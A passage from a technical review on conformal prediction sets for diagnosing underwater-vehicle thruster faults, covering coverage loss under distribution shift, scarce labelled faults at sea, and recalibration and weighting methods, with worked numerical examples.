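The Mallorca glider's unplanned problems were a small offset in its conductivity, temperature and depth sensor, a slow valve leak and unusually high energy use. The team could not test its diagnostic method on them because earlier deployments had not included the same failures. For a thruster classifier, an offset in measured motor current is more serious. If the current sensor starts to read 5% too high after calibration, every healthy thruster appears to be working harder than it is.

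Turbid water can affect a classifier that uses a camera to measure the vehicle's motion, though it has no direct effect on motor readings. In the tank experiments with the VideoRay Defender, the software found the vehicle's position from markers on the tank floor. If turbid water blurred the camera's view of the markers, errors in position would enter the force estimate and then the test for each thruster.

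*Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (Alam, 2026) measured how poor visibility affects object recognition. The images came from a vehicle in a test pool, and Alam added darkness, colour loss, haze and blur digitally. At the worst level, a classifier that used only the camera had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) of 46.1%, while one that combined the camera with sonar reached 61.5%. The experiment does not test acoustic noise, because the sonar data stayed unchanged at every level. The objects were also targets in the water rather than faults in the vehicle.

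Xu and colleagues note that sonar suffers from delays, limited bandwidth and multipath interference, in which echoes reach the receiver by several routes. If a vehicle uses sound to measure its position or speed, the resulting errors can make its motion appear inconsistent with its commands. These errors are also likely to persist; for example, a vehicle beside a harbour wall may receive the same false echo for minutes.

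### A single actuator in the water

Some components are much less sensitive to their surroundings. In *Design and In-Water Testing of a Fault-Detection System*, Kemp, Erickson and colleagues (2019) at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) tested a detector on a mass-shifter, a motor that changes a vehicle's pitch by sliding its battery back and forth. The detector was meant to catch overloads, which occur when the motor drives the battery too far past the end of its track.

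The detector subtracts the normal motor current from the measured current and raises an alarm if the difference stays above a threshold for a set number of readings. Normal current depends on pitch, because the motor has to lift the battery when the vehicle is tilted. Kemp and colleagues measured a change of 0.055 amperes per radian on a tilting table. A tilt of 31 degrees therefore changes the normal current by 30 milliamperes, which is as large as the threshold they needed. Without a correction for pitch, a steep dive could look like a developing fault.

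For the tests, the vehicle dived to 4 metres, stopped its propeller and levelled itself. Kemp and colleagues do not say whether this was in the sea or in a tank. Over 495 normal runs, the detector raised no false alarms at thresholds above 30 milliamperes. It caught all 30 injected faults at every threshold they tried. At 30 milliamperes, detection took up to three seconds. The mechanism took about ten seconds to fail after first contact with the stop, so the vehicle had about seven seconds to react. The false alarms at lower thresholds came from the surge of current when the motor started and from delays in the data buffer, not from the water.

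If the next normal run is exchangeable with the 495, the rank argument behind conformal prediction limits the chance that its highest residual exceeds all of theirs to at most 1 in 496, or 0.2%. For the 30 faults, the corresponding chance of a miss is at most 1 in 31, or 3.2%. Both figures assume that the next run is on the same vehicle in the same conditions. The tests involved only one type of fault, so they measured detection and not isolation.

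Kemp and colleagues expected a thruster to be harder than the mass-shifter. The mass-shifter depends on one outside variable, pitch, and they could measure its normal behaviour completely in the laboratory. A thruster works differently in level travel, diving, climbing and swimming at the surface, and laboratory tests can reproduce only some of these conditions. The team planned to collect thruster data at sea later in 2019. Their success with the mass-shifter is good evidence that a fixed threshold can work when engineers measure and correct for every important influence, which is difficult for a thruster.

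### Why labelled faults are scarce at sea

It is hard to fix a poor calibration set by collecting labelled faults at sea, because there are few safe ways to cause them. Kemp and colleagues injected only faults that they could reverse and repeat. They left out a broken connection between motor and battery because making it reversible would have required major changes to the vehicle. The Mallorca team had to recover and relaunch the glider several times to remove and replace its wings.

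Natural faults are rare as well. The four glider deployments lasted 128 days in total and covered about 2,700 kilometres. Counting one main anomaly per deployment gives one every 32 days. A 13-class thruster monitor needs at least 108 labelled faults, nine for each of its twelve fault classes, to set separate thresholds at 90% coverage. Collecting them at that rate would take more than nine years of vehicle time, even if the faults were evenly spread across the classes. This underestimates the time, because Yang and colleagues chose deployments that contained anomalies.

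Faults at sea are often confirmed late. On 12 November 2021, a glider called USF-Gansett suddenly rolled 47 degrees and pitched to 54 degrees. The deployment ended on 8 December, and only after recovery did the team find what looked like tooth marks on the hull, cuts in its netting and a bent wing. A shark strike is the likely explanation, but a label that arrives 26 days later is too late to correct a threshold on that mission. Another glider, USF-Stella, came back with a broken wing support after several apparent strikes, and its team could not tell which one broke it.

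Pilots ashore also receive very little of the data they would need to label a fault sooner. These gliders usually surfaced every four hours to transmit. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a transmission contains fewer than 30 variables at intervals of 18 to 1,800 seconds, often from only every third or fourth dive. The glider stores about 3,000 variables roughly once a second, so its full record holds at least 1,800 times as many values. For the glider USF-Sam, the algorithm raised its alarm at about 20:00 on 11 March 2023 with the full record, and at about 03:00 the next morning with only the transmitted data. A vehicle that stays submerged has to rely on acoustic links, which Xu and colleagues describe as slow and low in bandwidth.

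A calibration set of confirmed faults would differ from the faults that vehicles experience, even if a team collected it patiently and every reading came from the sea. Vehicles that never return provide no full record and no damage to inspect, so the most serious faults are the least likely to have confirmed labels. Faults that leave visible marks are also easier to confirm than a brief tangle that comes loose before recovery.

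## Coverage measured in controlled experiments

The thruster studies do not report coverage, but researchers have measured it on other kinds of data. Those results are informative about deployment only if the calibration and test cases come from different conditions, and in many experiments they come from the same conditions.

### Bearings, hydraulics and rocket-engine valves

Three studies apply prediction sets to machine faults. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2025) diagnoses bearing faults from vibration. *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems* (Bùi, 2026) diagnoses four parts of a hydraulic test rig at once. *Uncertainty-Aware and Risk-Controlled Identification of Abnormal Parametric Changes* (Basora, Demange-Chryst and colleagues,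 2026) continues the earlier work on simulated rocket-engine valves.

| | Bearings | Hydraulic rig | Engine valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Vibration from two test rigs | 1,440 one-minute cycles, 17 sensors | 4,691 simulated runs |
| Classifier | Five small neural networks | Random forest for each component | Gradient-boosted trees |
| Possible answers | 4 | 144 | 9 |
| Target coverage (1 − α) | 90% | 95% | 90% |
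| Measured coverage | At or above target | 94.6% of ten-cycle blocks | 99% of detected faults |
| Average set size | 3.0 to 3.8 | 13.7 | 1.1 to 2.2, depending on the fault |
| Calibration and test data | Two halves of one dataset | Random split | Random split, plus a second simulated dataset |

In the bearing study, Mei and colleagues trained networks on one rig and tested them on the other, in both directions. Accuracy was between 24% and 36%, where guessing among the four conditions would give 25%. Coverage still met every target because they used half of the new rig's test data to set the threshold and the other half to measure coverage. The study therefore did not test whether a threshold set on one machine maintains coverage on another.

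The classifiers were so poor that the prediction sets were of little use. Sets built without the vibration data, by including each label at random with 90% probability, would average 3.6 labels. In three of the ten combinations of network and direction, the actual sets were larger on average.

Mei and colleagues also claim that their alarm rule limits false alarms to α, which does not follow. The rule reports a fault whenever the set contains a fault label. Coverage limits how often a healthy bearing's set omits "normal", but a set with all four labels includes "normal" and still triggers the alarm. The average set sizes at α = 0.1 imply that at least two thirds of the sets had two or more labels, and every such set triggers the alarm.

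The hydraulic study addresses a problem that also affects thrusters. The rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator each have three or four possible conditions, which makes 144 combinations, and each component has its own classifier and prediction set. If each set has 95% coverage and misses are independent, all four sets are right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and Bùi measured 82%. With the random forest, every set was right in only 55% of blocks of ten cycles with the same component conditions.

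To fix this, Bùi scores each block by the highest true-label score across all four components and ten cycles, and sets the threshold using those block scores. Block coverage rose to 94.6%, and the sets averaged 13.7 of the 144 combinations. With logistic regression, a simpler classifier, coverage was 97.1%, but the sets averaged 103.9 combinations, which would give a maintenance crew almost no guidance.

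A vehicle with six thrusters could use the same design, with a separate prediction set for each thruster. If each set had 95% coverage and their misses were independent, all six would be correct only about 74% of the time, so the threshold would have to be chosen for joint coverage. The advantage of separate sets is that they can represent two thrusters failing together, which a single list of 13 labels cannot.

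All of these figures come from random splits of the 144 combinations, so theory predicts coverage near the target. In a more informative side experiment, Bùi applied the same thresholds to cycles that the rig's operators had flagged as possibly not yet steady. The random forest's block coverage fell from 94.6% to 83.0%, and its coverage of single cycles from 98.5% to 89.4%. Logistic regression lost only three points of block coverage, mainly because its sets contained nearly every label. The 83% is rough, with a standard deviation of 24 points across the 30 splits. Some unsteady stretches were also long, which gave them more chances of a miss. A thruster monitor calibrated on steady runs would face a similar change whenever the vehicle started, stopped or turned.

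Bùi used OpenAI's Codex to write code and draft text, and the preprint still contains a note that the human authors must check the data, code and results before submission. The rig data are public, so others can repeat the analysis, but the exact figures are best treated with some caution until someone does.

Basora and colleagues choose their threshold by a stricter procedure called "learn then test":

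1. List 200 candidate thresholds.
2. For each, use the calibration data to test two hypotheses: that coverage is below 90%, and that wrong labels make up more than 20% of an average set.
3. Keep the thresholds for which the data reject both. A correction for multiple testing limits the chance of keeping any bad threshold to 10%.
4. Among those left, use the one with the highest coverage on the calibration data.

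The 10% limit protects against an unlucky calibration set, as choosing a higher rank does in ordinary conformal prediction. This protection requires independent cases, but the study's cases are only approximately independent because the calibration set can include several segments of the same run.

Among faults that an earlier detection stage had caught, coverage was 99% on both test sets. Among runs that passed a filter for unfamiliar data, that stage detected 80% of faults in the first test set and 73% in the second, so an operator would receive a prediction set containing the true fault in about 79% and 72% of those faulty runs. The detector missed 69% of excess dry friction cases in the second test set, so coverage of that fault cannot exceed 31% there. Basora and colleagues had also excluded two fault types that looked too much like normal operation.

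Healthy runs make up 15% of the second dataset, compared with 11% of the first. If nothing else had changed, the detector would have missed each fault as often as before, but its miss rate for dry friction rose from 51% to 69%. The signals for a given fault must therefore have changed too. Isolation coverage held up, but most of the harder cases never reached the isolation stage. Both datasets are simulated and omit the effect of temperature on the motor.

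A shared threshold can fail on rare faults even without shift. *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning* (Chen and Zeng, 2026) used real photographs, with about 45 good welds for every defective one, and a fixed split into training, calibration and test images. With the weaker network, the conformal stage caught 6.9% of defects using one threshold and 86.9% using a separate threshold for each class. With a network trained to give defects more weight, the figures were 85.0% and 89.5%. An experiment on shift therefore needs to measure coverage for each class before and after the shift, or a problem with rare classes could be mistaken for an effect of the new conditions.

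### Eight tasks during the pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested thresholds on company sales records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The eight tasks each involved predicting one field of an order, such as its payment terms, from the other fields. The training records predate February 2020. Lee used half of the records from February to July 2020 to set the thresholds and the other half to measure coverage in the same period. The test records date from after July 2020, so the thresholds were only months old when tested.

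Lee used the adaptive score, α = 0.1 and LightGBM, which builds a classifier from many small decision trees in sequence. Each task had at least 35,000 calibration records, so sampling error in the threshold was negligible. The coverage figures are averages over 50 models that differ only in random seed. The last column gives the drop in coverage when Lee replaced LightGBM with a small neural network.

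| Field to predict | Classes | Share of the top input | Coverage, February–July | Coverage, after July | Drop with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 54% | 90.8% | 13.7% | 61 points |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 51% | 93.5% | 21.8% | 67 points |
| Shipping point | 69 | 49% | 91.2% | 72.7% | 82 points |
| Sales group | 459 | 47% | 83.6% | 12.4% | 78 points |
| Sales office | 25 | 43% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0 points |
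| Delivery terms, by item | 13 | 29% | 95.0% | 83.7% | 24 points |
| Plant | 35 | 24% | 92.0% | 81.4% | 27 points |
| Delivery terms, by order | 13 | 24% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 42 points |

Coverage after July ranged from 12% to almost 100%, and coverage a few months earlier was a poor predictor of which tasks would fail. Lee attributes the worst failures to reliance on a single input. The third column shows the most important input's share of the model's total input importance. Across the eight tasks, this share has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the drop in coverage. For shipping conditions and sales group, the dominant input was the order's identification number, and almost none of the identification numbers in the test records had occurred in training. The sales-office model also had a dominant input, the sales organisation, but most sales organisations stayed the same.

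New order numbers can't be the whole explanation. In a pre-pandemic comparison, Lee trained on 2018 records, calibrated on early 2019 and tested on late 2019, and coverage fell by at most two points, even though the late 2019 orders presumably had new numbers too. The explanation is also harder to check because the appendix doesn't list the order number among the inputs for these tasks.

The choice of score may also have contributed to the loss of coverage. For shipping conditions, accuracy rose by 12 points after July while coverage fell by 72. Lee used the adaptive score without its random number, so a very confident top label can score above the threshold and be excluded from the set even when it is correct. In one of the 50 models, the average true-label score for this task rose from 0.54 in calibration to 0.98 in testing. The predictions also became more confident, which Lee interprets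 as confident mistakes. Some may instead have been correct answers that the threshold excluded. Always including the top label would prevent such exclusions.

Three standard shift detectors raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but the strength of the alarm was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage (rank correlation at most 0.19). One detector trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones, and the classifier was right more than 99.9% of the time. Another was counted as firing at a value of 0.002, far below its conventional alarm level of 0.1, so its alarm adds little evidence to that of the other two.

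Such detectors could not separate the tasks because five of the tasks predict different fields of the same orders from largely the same inputs. A detector that only compares inputs has to give nearly the same result for all five, but their coverage losses ranged from 0.1 to 77 points. Similarly, a detector on an underwater vehicle might register a change in the water without showing whether the fault labels' scores have changed.

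Coverage under shift also depended on the model and its random seed. For shipping conditions, coverage fell by 72 points with LightGBM but by only 1 point with CatBoost, a similar tree-based method. On sales group, half of the 50 LightGBM models trained with different random seeds covered 0.5% of cases or fewer, while a few covered far more and raised the average to 12.4%. An engineer who retrains a thruster classifier therefore can't assume that the new version will have the same coverage under shift as the old one.

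Lee suggests treating a model as vulnerable if one input accounts for more than 40% of its total input importance. This threshold seems unsuitable for a thruster network. With the small neural network, the correlation was only 0.43 and not statistically significant, and coverage on the sales group fell by 78 points even though the top input's share was just 28%.

### Photographs and sketches

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) set thresholds on ordinary photographs and kept them fixed for other kinds of image. They tested three networks (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP) that classify an image by comparing it with written class names. They calibrated on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which span 1,000 classes, with a target coverage of 90%.

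With the adaptive score, coverage was 87% to 89% on a newly collected set of similar photographs and 86% on sketches. On photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, it ranged from 65% to 82% depending on the network. The simple score's coverage was lower, at 77% to 84% on sketches and 29% to 45% on the selected photographs. These results further support using the adaptive score when conditions may change, although its prediction sets are large, averaging 11.6 labels for CLIP on the original photographs and 15.6 on the new ones.

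Coverage on sketches averaged 86%, but between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and the lowest was 0%. With 50 sketches per class, almost no class would fall below 70% by chance if its true coverage were 90%. Sharma and Dutta could not have identified the low-coverage classes beforehand, because a class's accuracy on photographs had almost no relation to its coverage on sketches (a rank correlation of 0.14 for CLIP).

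Separate thresholds for each class raised the worst class's coverage on photographs from about 20% to between 52% and 55%. On sketches, the same thresholds left the share of classes with coverage below 70% essentially unchanged. The thresholds that sketches required had a rank correlation of at most 0.20 with those calculated from photographs. With a coverage target of 99.9%, CLIP's worst class still had only 31% coverage, with prediction sets that averaged 453 of the 1,000 labels. A method that adjusts the scores using unlabelled sketches restored average coverage to about 90% but left the worst class's coverage at zero.

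This limits the earlier argument for class-conditional thresholds on a vehicle. They are still the better choice for rare faults, but they may be as outdated as a shared threshold if fouling or a current changes the readings each fault produces.

### Choosing a test for thruster data

| Test design | Example | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Two halves of the bearing data | The code and the arithmetic are correct | Contains no shift |
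| Held-out condition, place or period | Unsteady hydraulic cycles, records from after July 2020 | Whether a threshold transferred to that condition | Several causes can change together |
| Synthetic corruption | Noise added to photographs | How coverage falls as one change grows | The change may be unrealistic |

A random split is still worth running first. If coverage misses the target by more than chance allows, the engineers have a mistake to find before they study any shift. But the theory makes coverage close to the target almost certain on a random split.

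Testing on a condition held out of calibration shows whether coverage holds when deployment data differ from calibration data, as they can at sea. Coverage can fall far below its target. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney-disease classifiers, coverage at a 90% target was between 80% and 98% on test patients from the original dataset but between 21% and 25% on a separate hospital cohort. Choosing one of the two possible labels at random would have covered about half of the patients.

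Testing on one held-out condition isn't enough to show that a classifier transfers well, because some conditions are much easier than others. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026) reports accuracy, not coverage, on bearing faults. Eight diagnosis methods ranged from 53% to 88% on one condition, but all were above 99% on another.

Synthetic corruption lets engineers increase one kind of change in steps. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies noise, blur and fog to photographs at five levels each. An ordinary threshold lost coverage under all three. Methods designed to tolerate a limited shift did better but also lost coverage as the corruption grew. Engineers could test a thruster classifier in a similar way by adding a larger and larger offset to the recorded motor current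 until coverage drops below, say, 80%. This requires no new voyages, but it could miss the effect of marine growth, which changes motor current and vehicle speed together.

The most useful next experiment would probably be a held-out test in a tank. Yin and colleagues' thruster data already include four forward speeds. Engineers could calibrate on three speeds, measure coverage on the fourth, and repeat this with each speed held out in turn. They could also run this kind of test on the simulated BlueROV2 missions.

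Such a test needs enough cases per class. Suppose all 13 classes of a thruster monitor truly have 90% coverage, and engineers test each on 20 independent readings. The chance that at least one class shows 80% coverage or less is about 84%. Similarly, in *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) could not demonstrate an improvement in the worst class with fewer than roughly 35 test images per class, even for a method that had access to the test labels. To account for this, Sharma and Dutta simulate how low the worst class would fall by chance if coverage were correct, and compare the measured value with that.

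Some of these results apply directly to thrusters because they are arithmetic. Separate sets for several components are all correct at once less often than each is alone, and a detector that misses faults lowers the coverage an operator gets. The losses will not be the same size for thrusters. Order numbers have no obvious counterpart in thruster data unless engineers include an input such as elapsed mission time or run number, which they should avoid, and sketches differ from photographs in ways that seawater does not differ from tank water. The unevenness of the losses is more likely to recur, since it appeared in both sales records and images, so a thruster monitor could keep nearly 90% coverage on average at sea and still miss one particular fault almost every time.

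## Recalibrating with new labels or known weights

The simplest way to fix an outdated threshold is to compute a new one from labelled readings taken at the new site. Engineers repeat the calibration they did ashore without retraining the classifier. The coverage guarantee then holds for that site, even if the classifier was trained only on simulated data.

### What a site calibration costs

In the earlier normal example, every true-label score rises by one standard deviation at sea, and coverage falls from 90% to 61%. A threshold computed from 20 labelled sea readings brings average coverage back to about 90%, with a standard deviation of 6 points across calibration sets. These readings have to replace the tank readings, because adding them to 1,000 from the tank only moves the threshold from 1.28 to 1.31 and raises coverage at sea to 62%.

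The table shows how much data recalibration requires for a monitor with 13 classes and a 90% target. It counts one reading per class per mission because readings from the same mission are not independent.

| Aim | Labelled readings | Missions, if each includes all 13 conditions | Missions, if each has one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A threshold for each class | 117 | 9 | 117 |
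| The same, with 95% confidence that a given class reaches 90% | 377 | 29 | 377 |
| The same, with 95% confidence that a given class is within 5 points of 90% | 1,664 | 128 | 1,664 |

Nearly all of this effort goes into the faults, which account for 12 of the 13 classes. Healthy readings are easy to collect because every ordinary mission produces thousands of them. With class-conditional thresholds, coverage of healthy readings depends only on the "no fault" threshold. A crew could therefore reset that threshold after nine missions on which it had confirmed that the vehicle was sound, and keep the tank thresholds for the faults. This restores the guarantee for healthy readings only, but it looks like a sensible first step because currents, marine growth and wear all tend to make healthy thrusters look weak.

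Software could imitate some faults at sea by sending a motor a smaller command than it records. This is quick and reversible, but it would not reproduce the extra current that a motor draws when fishing line is wrapped around its shaft.

A team that also uses site data to retrain the classifier should calibrate on missions not used for retraining. Lawal and colleagues tested this kind of separation on simulated turbofan engines, with a 95% coverage target and no distribution shift. A standard conformal method covered 96% of values on new engines when it was calibrated on whole engines the model had not seen, but 90% when training and calibration shared engines. Coverage in the worst band of remaining life fell from 90% to 78%. Sharing engines also made the intervals about a quarter narrower, so they looked more precise despite their lower coverage.

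### Weighting readings by their inputs

If new labels are too expensive, engineers can sometimes reuse the old ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to the calibration readings that resemble deployment. Their method requires covariate shift, a change only in how often each input occurs. The weight of an input is its likelihood ratio:

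w(x) = (density of x in deployment) / (density of x in calibration)

For a new reading x, the software divides each weight by the total, including the new reading's own weight:

p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x))

p_new = w(x) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x))

These weights then set the threshold as in the fixed-weight method of Barber and colleagues. The threshold is the smallest calibration score such that the scores at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α. Exact likelihood ratios restore the full coverage guarantee under covariate shift, whereas fixed weights only limit the loss of coverage.

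The proof again starts from an unordered bag of n + 1 cases. The likelihood that case i is the new one is the deployment density of x_i times the calibration densities of all the other inputs. Dividing by the product of the calibration densities of all n + 1 inputs leaves w(x_i). Case i is therefore the new one with probability p_i instead of 1/(n+1), and the rank argument works as before with these unequal probabilities. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability.

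The 19 calibration scores from the first example gave an ordinary threshold of 0.72. If calibration conditions are 80% straight runs and 20% turns, and the mission plan has 40% straight runs and 60% turns, then a straight run has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and a turn has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3. In this example, four of the 19 readings are turns, with scores of 0.19, 0.44, 0.72 and 0.94.

- **The new reading is from a straight run.** The total weight is 15 × 0.5 + 4 × 3 + 0.5 = 20, so the scores up to the threshold must have a weight of at least 18. Those up to 0.72 have only 16.5, so the threshold is 0.94. The reading in the earlier table of five faults would now have four labels in its set instead of two.
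- **The new reading is from a turn.** The total is 22.5, and 90% of that is 20.25. All 19 calibration readings together have a weight of 19.5, so no finite threshold is high enough and the set contains every label.

The second result follows a general rule. The calibration scores' normalized weights sum to 1 − p_new, so they cannot reach 1 − α if p_new exceeds α. At a 90% target, the calibration weights must add up to at least nine times the new reading's weight. When all weights are equal, this means at least nine calibration readings. Since calibration weights average about 1, an input with weight w needs roughly 9w calibration readings. That is 27 for the turns in this example and 180 for a manoeuvre that is 20 times as common on the mission as in the tank.

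When the only change is in the mix of a few known conditions, such as straight runs and turns, setting a separate threshold for each condition is simpler than weighting. It needs only nine readings per condition and gives 90% coverage in each. Weighting is more useful when a condition varies continuously, as speed does.

### Effective sample size and estimated weights

Unequal weights make the threshold depend on fewer readings. A common approximation for how many equally weighted readings would be as informative is the effective sample size:

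n_eff = (w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²)

In the example this is 19.5² / 39.75, or about 9.6, so weighting halves the effective size of the calibration set.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aerofoils, with five inputs and a 90% target. Without shift, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test values. When they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting with the exact likelihood ratios raised it to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between random splits. The unweighted method's coverage without shift varied by almost the same amount when they cut its calibration set to the effective sample size.

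Engineers rarely know the likelihood ratio, but they can estimate it without fault labels. They train a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If this classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels. On the aerofoil data, weights estimated by logistic regression and by a random forest both gave 91.0% coverage. The test favoured logistic regression, because the artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

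The random forest sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which would make the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. A thruster monitor could easily have the same problem. If a classifier separated tank readings from sea readings perfectly, these limits would give every tank reading a weight of 1/99 and every sea reading a weight of 99. A finite threshold would then require about 88,000 tank readings. In Lee's sales records, a classifier could tell old records from new ones more than 99.9% of the time, so weighting by all the inputs would probably have failed.

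Leaving out inputs that identify the site but don't help identify the fault, such as water temperature, helps. Another option is to weight by the variable that caused the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the likelihood ratio of a simple variable is enough if only that variable's distribution changes and the distribution of everything else given that variable stays the same. The straight-run and turn weights work this way, since they come from the mission plan and don't require a density estimate for the motor readings.

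If weights fixed before calibration are wrong, they are still exactly right for some other deployment distribution, so coverage falls below its target by at most the total variation distance between that distribution and the true one. Suppose turns make up 60% of the planned mission but 80% of the actual one. The distance is 0.2, so with a 90% target, coverage is at least 70%. Actual coverage can be higher. If the weighted threshold covers 96% of straight runs and 86% of turns, it is 88%. The bound is of little use when the weights come from a flexible classifier, because the distance is then unknown.

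### Weighting on seven engineering datasets

Lawal and colleagues tested weighting under shifts of increasing severity, in a benchmark of 12 regression methods on seven datasets with a 95% coverage target. These methods return numeric intervals instead of sets of labels, so an infinite interval corresponds to a set with every label. On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of values on every dataset.

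They also built two kinds of shift. In a soft shift, calibration and test data overlap, but the test data are skewed towards one end, such as hotter days for a power plant. In a hard shift, the test data lie beyond the calibration range on five datasets and come from a new fault type or season on the other two. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always return a finite interval each averaged between 40% and 75% coverage. The twelfth, weighted conformal prediction with weights estimated by logistic regression, can return infinite intervals, and the table gives coverage only for its finite ones.

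| Quantity predicted | Soft shift: effective sample size | Soft shift: infinite intervals | Soft shift: coverage | Hard shift: infinite intervals | Hard shift: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance | 7 | 76% | 90% | 100% | – |
| Building heating load | 12 | 54% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Air pollution | 125 | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |
| Ship turbine wear | 130 | 0% | 94% | 100% | – |
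| Power plant output | 172 | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Remaining engine life | 203 | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |

Weighting helped under soft shift when the effective sample was large enough. On the six datasets other than engine life, it raised average coverage from 91% to 95% and coverage in the worst subgroup from 83% to 92%. With an effective sample above 120, almost every interval was finite.

Too little labelled data from the relevant conditions caused the infinite intervals, and better weights would not have prevented them. Lawal and colleagues had created the shift in those six datasets themselves, so they knew the exact weights. With exact weights, 28% of intervals were infinite, compared with 26% with estimated weights. A thruster team would do better to collect more readings at the speeds it expects to use than to refine its density estimates.

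The coverage guarantee is also less informative than it seems when many intervals are infinite, because every infinite interval counts as a success. On the yacht data, where 76% of intervals were infinite, the method could reach 95% overall coverage even if only 79% of the finite intervals contained the true value. In the hard-shift result for concrete, an extreme case, only 67% of finite intervals contained the true value, yet overall coverage was 99%. A thruster team that uses weights should therefore report how often the prediction set contains every label, and measure coverage separately on the other sets.

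For engine life and air pollution under hard shift, many intervals stayed finite because the new inputs overlapped the old ones. Those intervals had good coverage, but no theorem guaranteed it, because the relation between the inputs and the predicted quantity had changed.

### Weighting readings by their labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, adapt the weighted method to label shift, in which only the frequency of each fault changes. The weight now belongs to the label:

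w(y) = (frequency of y in deployment) / (frequency of y in calibration)

The new reading's label is unknown, so the software tries each candidate. For candidate y, it gives the new reading the weight w(y), computes the weighted threshold, and includes y in the prediction set if y's score is no higher than the threshold. Each label can therefore have a slightly different threshold. If engineers know the weights exactly, overall coverage is at least 1 − α.

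Suppose a team calibrates on 130 readings, ten from each of 13 classes, but in deployment 97.6% of readings are "no fault" and each of the twelve faults makes up 0.2%. Each "no fault" calibration reading then has a weight of 0.976 × 13, or about 12.7, and each fault reading has a weight of 0.026. The effective sample size is 10.5. The 120 fault readings together have only 2.4% of the total calibration weight, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the ten "no fault" readings.

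This gives the right overall coverage but barely constrains coverage of the faults. Class-conditional thresholds make much better use of the same 130 readings, since ten per class are enough at a 90% target.

Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend considering class-conditional thresholds when each label has plenty of calibration data, and note that these thresholds can produce larger prediction sets. Label weighting makes more sense when a team cares about the overall error rate, or has many classes with too few readings in each.

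Label weights are easier to estimate than input weights because there is one number per class instead of a function of every sensor. Podkopaev and Ramdas estimate them with Black Box Shift Estimation. This method uses labelled calibration data to measure how often the classifier returns each label for each true fault, and unlabelled deployment readings to measure how often it returns each label now. It then solves for the new fault frequencies. With estimated weights, the coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. On a wine-quality dataset with altered class frequencies, coverage was close to the target with exact weights and slightly below it with estimated weights. The uncorrected method did worse than both.

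### A current that makes healthy thrusters look weak

Neither kind of weighting works if the water changes the readings a healthy thruster produces. In the earlier thrust example, a 10% shortfall appeared in 2% of healthy readings and 40% of readings with a partial loss, and the two conditions were equally common. Suppose a steady current now makes the shortfall appear in 40% of healthy readings too. The table lists the four possible cases, with scores from a classifier that learned the tank probabilities exactly.

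| True condition | Reading | Score of the true label | Share in the tank | Share in the current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial loss | Shortfall | 0.05 | 20% | 20% |
| Healthy | No shortfall | 0.38 | 49% | 30% |
| Partial loss | No shortfall | 0.62 | 30% | 30% |
| Healthy | Shortfall | 0.95 | 1% | 20% |

The tank threshold for 90% coverage is 0.62. In the current, it misses every healthy reading with a shortfall, so coverage falls to 80%. With very large samples, the available corrections would do the following:

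- **Input weights.** Shortfalls are now 1.9 times as common, so they count for more. But in the tank data 95% of shortfalls are partial losses, and weighting preserves that proportion. The threshold stays at 0.62. The weighted calculation predicts 98% coverage, and the true figure is still 80%.
- **Exact label weights.** The two conditions are as common as before, so both weights are 1 and nothing changes.
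- **Estimated label weights.** If the classifier returns "partial loss" for every shortfall, it now does so for 40% of readings. In the tank, that rate occurred only when every thruster had a partial loss. The estimate is therefore that no healthy thrusters remain, and the threshold is still 0.62.
- **Separate tank thresholds.** The "no fault" threshold is 0.38, which covers only 60% of healthy readings in the current. Overall coverage is again 80%.
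- **A new "no fault" threshold from the site.** Healthy readings taken in the current raise this threshold to 0.95, and coverage is restored. Every set now contains both labels, which is correct because the two conditions produce identical readings.

Only the last correction uses labels from the new conditions, and it uses the ones that are easy to collect. The example also shows that a plausible weighted result is not evidence that its assumption holds, because without labels, readings taken in the water current look exactly like those from a vehicle whose thrusters have all worn.

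### Auditing the old classifier

Site recalibration restores average coverage, but the misses may still be concentrated where the classifier is out of date. Zhou and colleagues address this with Audited Conformal Prediction, which uses part of the new labelled data to predict when the old classifier is wrong. This is easier than relearning every fault because there are only two possible outcomes, right or wrong. The method requires no assumption about the kind of shift.

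Their first algorithm changes the classifier's probabilities:

1. Split the labelled site readings at random into two halves.
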